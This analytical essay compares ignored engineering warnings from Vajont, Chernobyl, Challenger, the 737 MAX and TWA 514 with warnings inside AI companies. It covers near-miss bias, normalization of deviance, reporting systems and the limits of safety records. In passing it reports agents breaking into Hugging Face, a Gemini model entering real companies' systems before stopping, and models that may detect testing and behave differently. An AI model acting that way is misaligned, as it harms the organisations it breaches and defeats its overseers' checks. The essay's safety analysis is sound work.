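| Case | Who warned | How specific | Main answer | What the warner got wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vajont dam | Villagers, a journalist, the company's own consultant | A named slope, and by 1961 a volume | Prosecution, monitoring, a bypass tunnel | Merlin gave a fifth of the volume and did not foresee a wave over an intact dam | About 1,910 deaths |
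| Kyshtym | An exiled biologist | A past accident, loosely described | Soviet secrecy; ridicule from Britain's nuclear chief | The year, the place and the kind of explosion; probably the death toll | Soviet admission in 1989 |
| American reactors | Outside scientists; engineers at a manufacturer and a utility | From a worst-case estimate to one instruction about pumps | A withheld estimate, a reassuring number, unanswered memos | Outside critics concentrated on large pipe breaks | About half a core melted; few or no deaths |
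| RBMK reactors | The reactor's own scientific authority | A named defect and a remedy | Agreement, but no new rods | It considered half power, not the very low power of the accident | 31 deaths by the official count, and later cancers |
| DC-10 and 737 MAX | A contractor's engineer, accident investigators, Boeing employees | A door and a floor; a faulty sensor | Bulletins to airlines; a procedure for pilots | Applegate, little; Pierson blamed factory defects, which are not an established cause | 346 deaths from each defect |
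| *Challenger* | The contractor's engineers | A named seal and a temperature | A demand for proof | Their charts left out the undamaged flights | Seven deaths |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Seismologists, the company's own engineers | A wave height and a rough probability | Further study | The model had the highest water arriving from the south | Three meltdowns |
| Colliders | Members of the public, a few scientists | Named mechanisms | Published analysis | Almost certainly the hazard itself | No accident |
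| Public warnings about AI | Company heads, researchers, campaigners | Mostly general | Attacks on motive, a voluntary accord, short delays | Too early to say | Open |
| Warnings inside AI companies | Employees, many of them unnamed | From missing monitors to human extinction | Schedule first; pauses after an accident | Nothing known about the monitors; the forecasts are untested | Break-in at Hugging Face |

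Several of these people named a specific part and a remedy, but their operators still made no adequate repair in time. Nearly all of the warnings contained some mistake, though these seldom made the remedy useless. For example, a stronger cabin floor would have helped regardless of why the door failed. An operator should therefore ask whether the proposed remedy would still be worth having if the warning were only roughly right, because checking whether every detail is right tells it little.

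People outside the operator drew most of the personal attacks. Warnings from employees and contractors more often led to silence, more study or a demand for proof, probably because a manager can leave an internal memo unanswered without anyone noticing.

CERN and Brookhaven published the fullest answers, but theirs was the only hazard among these cases that almost certainly does not exist. A favourable analysis is much easier to publish, so the table gives no evidence that publishing prevents accidents.

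### Why luck looks like safety

An operator can usually respond to a warning by pointing to a record of safe operation. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people interpret such a record when luck contributed to it. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which chance helped to avert failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both very differently from the one who failed.

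In the next experiments, participants had to choose between a safer and a riskier course. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier course more often. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

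A near miss can be real evidence of safety, so someone who sees a system survive may reasonably think it a little stronger than before. But that person should then lower their estimate of the risk as well as their feeling of it, and these participants apparently lowered only the feeling. A manager could therefore quote the correct risk in a meeting and still act as if it were smaller. It is less certain whether a committee with years of data behaves like a student in a paid exercise.

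The effect also appeared with hurricanes, a more familiar hazard. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), people who had previously escaped harm by chance were less willing to evacuate. The participants included members of the general public and risk analysts, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011).

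Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Google's account of its Gemini model encourages the first interpretation by emphasising that the model stopped whenever it recognised a real company's systems. But Gemini was already inside those systems when it stopped, so the incidents can also be seen as disasters that almost happened.

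### Thirty-three studies of drift

Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance has spread far beyond NASA. For *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (2023), Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues searched four databases and found 33 usable papers on high-risk industries. The papers commonly mention production pressure, culture and a lack of bad consequences. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector.

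The review is weaker support than that. Its search terms selected papers that already used the concept, so it was unlikely to find industries where the concept fails. Fourteen of the papers concern healthcare, two aviation and one nuclear power. Most are conceptual articles or rely on other people's data. One person did the coding, and Sedlar and colleagues call their model "preliminary and untested". Eight of nine papers on energy and process industries discussed people becoming used to risk, but only three of the 14 on healthcare did. The review shows that many researchers find Vaughan's idea useful, but it doesn't show how often drift occurs or how often it ends in an accident.

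Some of the better evidence again comes from NASA. Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2013 paper in which Dillon, Rogers, Madsen and Tinsley counted the anomalies NASA reported on shuttle flights. NASA reported anomalies less often as flights accumulated before each of the two disasters. Dillon and her co-authors think NASA had come to regard many anomalies as normal and stopped reporting them. But engineers also fix faults as they gain experience, so the decline proves little unless someone checks which faults had actually been fixed.

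### Knowing how it ended

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. He told some participants that a particular outcome had occurred and did not tell others the result. He then asked how likely each outcome had been, given the description. People who had been told that the British won put the chance of a British victory at about 57 per cent, compared with about 34 per cent among those who had not been told the result. Knowing the result still affected people's estimates when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

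Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also had students predict what would happen on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When the students later tried to recall their predictions, they tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

Anyone who reads about these ten cases has the same difficulty. A reader who knows that the valve stuck again at Three Mile Island cannot easily recover how Bert Dunn's memo looked to a busy manager in 1978. A fair test would mix such memos with others from the same files that led to nothing, hide the outcomes, and ask engineers which ones they would have acted on. If they could not pick out Dunn's, the manager's fault would be smaller than it now seems. (He would still have owed Dunn a reply.)

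### The false alarms

Hindsight affects how clear a warning looks, and selecting cases that ended in disaster creates a separate problem. Tinsley observes that near misses precede most man-made disasters and that organisations often fail to learn from them. Even if near misses preceded every disaster, most near misses might still lead to nothing. Researchers who start with disasters can't tell how often a near miss or a warning is followed by one.

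The best-known study of false alarms is by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms, in which governments had supposedly regulated something harmless. Of these, they judged only four to be false alarms: the 1976 US swine flu scare, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists still disagreed about it, or no government had regulated anything.

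Four false alarms in 88 cases is less than 5 per cent, but this doesn't measure how often warnings are false, because Hansen and Tickner started with alleged false alarms rather than all warnings. People also seldom write about warnings that nobody took seriously. Classifying the cases takes judgement too, since a case in which scientists still disagree is neither a confirmed false alarm nor a confirmed danger.

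Warnings about health and environmental hazards are also a poor guide to warnings about accidents. If a chemical harms people who are exposed to it every day, doctors can eventually compare them with people who are not. A warning about a rare accident may never be tested this way, because decades usually pass without an accident even when the warning is correct.

Occasional false alarms may do less damage to trust than operators fear, but constant warnings probably lose their effect. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of evacuations in South Carolina in 1996. Hurricane Bertha missed the state after officials had warned of it, and Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dow and Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect and did not find one. By contrast, Sedlar and colleagues cite research on train drivers who see cautionary signals throughout some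 journeys and have come to give them little weight.

### How many warnings an operator can act on

An operator cannot make an expensive change every time someone is worried. Suppose it receives 1,000 safety warnings, one of which will lead to an accident costing $1 billion if nobody acts. Before any investigation, each warning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that one. A remedy that would certainly prevent the accident is worth its price when it costs less than this chance multiplied by the cost of the accident, which here is $1 million.

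| Remedy | Cost | Chance needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to staff | $10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A redesign | $5 million | 1 in 200 |
| A long shutdown | $400 million | 2 in 5 |

On these figures, the operator should send an instruction after every warning, which would cost $10 million in total, provided the staff can absorb that many. It should not redesign after every warning, which would cost $5 billion, but it can investigate each one first. Suppose an investigation costs $50,000, has a 90 per cent chance of recognising the important warning, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 51 warnings, each with about a 1 in 57 chance of being the important one. That chance is high enough to justify a redesign but far too low to justify a shutdown.

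Investigating every warning and redesigning in those 51 cases would cost about $304 million and prevent an expected loss of $900 million. The operator would make an expensive change in response to about 5 per cent of its warnings. About 50 of the 51 redesigns would turn out to have been unnecessary, but the operator would still have been right to make them. It would also have a one in ten chance of missing the warning that mattered, so a single ignored warning does not prove that a company handles warnings badly.

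This makes a good policy hard to keep. A new manager who looked at the record would see fifty wasted redesigns, could cancel the programme, and might go several years without an accident. Sedlar and colleagues summarise a similar argument by Heimann (2005). In his account, organisations begin by guarding against accidents, but after a quiet period they start cutting precautions that seem wasteful, and they continue until a major failure.

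The invented figures also leave out the hardest part of the problem, that a real operator does not know how many of the warnings it receives are sound. It could find out more by recording every warning, including the ones it rejected, and what happened afterward.

### TWA 514 and the reporting system

A warning can also fail because it doesn't reach every company that needs it. On 1 December 1974, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 for its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet, which left almost no room above the ridge ahead. The Boeing 727 hit Mount Weather in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a clearance in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their airline, which had a programme for such reports, and United warned its own pilots,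 but there was no regular way for the warning to reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA opened a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began to collect the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others give their names so that an analyst can call them back, and NASA then removes the details that identify them. The FAA will generally not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though this does not apply to accidents or crimes.

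Barkett and colleagues want a similar system for AI. They describe the aviation system as anonymous, but strictly it is confidential, which is more useful because an analyst can ask the reporter for missing details. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to have internal reporting channels, but these alone would not have solved TWA's problem, since a report made inside one company need not reach its competitors.

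Reporting does not guarantee action. Someone with power over the operator also has to read the reports and be willing to use that power. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, a pilot filed a safety report calling the 737 MAX's flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The model kept flying until the second crash four months later.

### Investigators and the authority to stop

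After an accident, an operator that investigates itself has an interest in the result, as Aleksandrov's meetings on Chernobyl showed. The American alternative is the National Transportation Safety Board, which has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. Barkett and colleagues recommend it as a model because it answers to neither the FAA nor the industry and publishes its findings in full. The DC-10's floor stayed as it was after the board's warning, but publication made it easy to see how far the FAA's response fell short of the board's advice. METR's count of the agents in the Hugging Face attack was a useful step toward independent investigation, but METR has no legal power to demand a company's records.

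Authority to stop work applies before an accident happens. After the explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig killed 11 workers in 2010, American regulators required offshore operators to let any worker stop a task that seemed dangerous. The rig's owner already had such a policy, but it did not help because the crew misread a pressure test and thought the well was safe. Morton Thiokol in effect had a veto over *Challenger*'s launch, but its managers gave it up. The authority is most useful when held by people who can recognise the danger and have little to lose by acting on it.

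Barkett and colleagues would therefore give safety staff the power to delay a release and keep them outside the chain of managers who want to ship it. They would also require managers to answer safety objections in writing. That rule would have helped Dunn more than a veto, because he was waiting for a reply. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts goes further by making stopping the default, so nobody needs the courage to order it.

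It is hard to say how much any of these measures has achieved. Flying became much safer after 1974, but the FAA also responded to TWA 514 by requiring airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and navigation and engines improved. The case for confidential reporting rests on a sensible argument and many examples, but nobody has run a controlled comparison.

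### Barkett and colleagues on AI companies

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues described four mechanisms that they think are moving AI companies towards an accident. Two of these, production pressure and structural secrecy, appeared in Vaughan's account of NASA. The third is false assurance from prior success, in which people treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. The fourth is the weakening of independent oversight as regulators and companies grow used to cooperating.

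Barkett and colleagues see all four mechanisms in AI development. Companies compete with one another while their governments compete with China's. When a company releases a model that passed its tests and nothing terrible happens, people take this as proof that both the model and the tests were good. Safety researchers have left and said publicly that products came before safety. Companies also write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft. Barkett and colleagues add that each of their historical cases mainly illustrates one mechanism, whereas AI companies show all four at once. AI companies also have no mature standard to depart from. What the industry already does becomes the standard, so a practice that would look reckless elsewhere may not look like a departure.

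The argument is plausible, but all three of its historical cases ended badly, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". The same resignations and revised policies would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues note that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was. They reply that awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

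Dunn's instruction got lost between departments; nobody overruled him. Giving safety staff more authority would not fix that kind of failure. His case also does not fit their claim that in all three cases, people raised concerns through the proper channels and the organisation overruled them through its proper processes.

Their most useful suggestion is a way to tell drift from learning. A company that is learning should change its safety policy when it discovers something about safety, whereas drift should produce changes that follow competitors' actions and make the policy's language more permissive. Two changes in 2026 point in opposite directions. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and made any pause depend partly on its lead over competitors, while OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face attack. Two examples are too few to settle the question, but researchers could apply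 the test to every published revision, and the result might count against the theory.

Saarinen (2026), in *Invisible Risk*, compares AI with nuclear power and reaches similar recommendations, including independent oversight and mandatory incident reporting. He uses Chernobyl as his critical case and concludes that catastrophic failure in complex systems is "institutionally produced, not accidental". The other RBMK reactors are a problem for this claim, because they had the same kind of control rods and the same secretive ministries but did not explode. Institutions made the accident possible, but it also took a postponed test and a sudden loss of power that night.

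### Whether the old practices transfer

A common objection to applying safety practices from aircraft and reactors to AI is that they suit technologies that engineers understand. A probabilistic risk assessment needs failure rates for a system's parts, and nobody has these for the parts of an AI model. Backup systems need to fail independently, but a monitor built from a similar model may miss the same problems as the model it monitors. Unlike a valve, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI acknowledged a similar difficulty with its safety cases.

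Barkett and colleagues accept that AI failures are harder to define than the erosion of an O-ring. They think this makes the comparison more worrying, because people cannot correct failures they cannot see. That is a fair reason for caution, but not for thinking that a particular practice from aviation will work on AI.

The objection is strongest against calculated probabilities and much weaker against the practices that followed TWA 514. United could warn its pilots about a clearance they might misread without a theory of why pilots misread clearances. An operator also does not need such a theory to bring in an outside investigator, answer an objection in writing or make sure a monitor is switched on.

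The older technologies also look better understood now than they did at the time. The staff at Three Mile Island misread their water level, and those at Chernobyl did not know what their shutdown rods could do. Engineers learned much of what they now know about these machines from the accidents. Still, a company can copy nuclear safety procedures without making its own work safer. Sedlar and colleagues found several papers suggesting that a new protective measure can make staff feel invulnerable and encourage them to take shortcuts elsewhere.

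### How AI differs

AI developers give many of the warnings themselves, which neither Vaughan's sincere managers nor the amoral calculator would do. Amodei announces the danger and continues developing the technology on the grounds that others would build it anyway. The nearest older parallel is Convair, which risked having to pay for the DC-10's repair if it spoke first. If such a penalty for going first is the main obstacle, companies would need an agreement or a law that also binds their competitors, because better internal communication would not remove the penalty.

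There is no settled account of how a catastrophic AI failure would happen. Nobody knows what share of warnings are sound or how accurate an investigation would be, so an operator has almost no data for calculating whether to act on a warning. If the feared loss is everyone's death, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any remedy. But an operator that followed this rule would have to act on every alarming letter it received, so it still needs a way to judge which dangers are credible.

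Models also change too quickly to build up a long safety record. At a rate of r accidents a year, the chance of no accident in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 3. T years without an accident therefore rule out, with about 95 per cent confidence, only rates above 3/T. Four hundred reactor-years without a meltdown would have ruled out rates above about one meltdown per 133 reactor-years. Three months without an accident from a new AI model rule out only rates above 12 accidents a year. Companies run many copies of a model at once, so they gain experience of common failures much faster than this calculation implies. But the copies share the same defects, and companies learn little from millions of ordinary conversations about what a model will do when someone first gives it new tools or switches off its safeguards.

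AI regulators are also weaker. The FAA could ground an aircraft and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant, though they often hesitated. No American agency licenses an advanced AI model before a company trains or releases it, and the White House accord is voluntary. Barkett and colleagues argue that the expertise needed to judge these models comes from building them, so the gap between companies and outsiders grows each year. The FAA has the same difficulty, which is why it delegates so much to Boeing, but it starts with legal authority.

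The last difference is the possible size of an accident. The reporting system, the nuclear industry's inspection institute and the new RBMK rods all followed accidents that left people able to investigate and make changes. Barkett and colleagues warn that a sufficiently large AI failure might be neither recoverable nor clear enough to learn from, though they do not estimate how likely this is. If such a failure is a real possibility, AI companies will have to learn mainly from small incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, where the logs survived and outsiders could reconstruct much of what the agents did. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that people learn badly from such events because they easily mistake them for successes.
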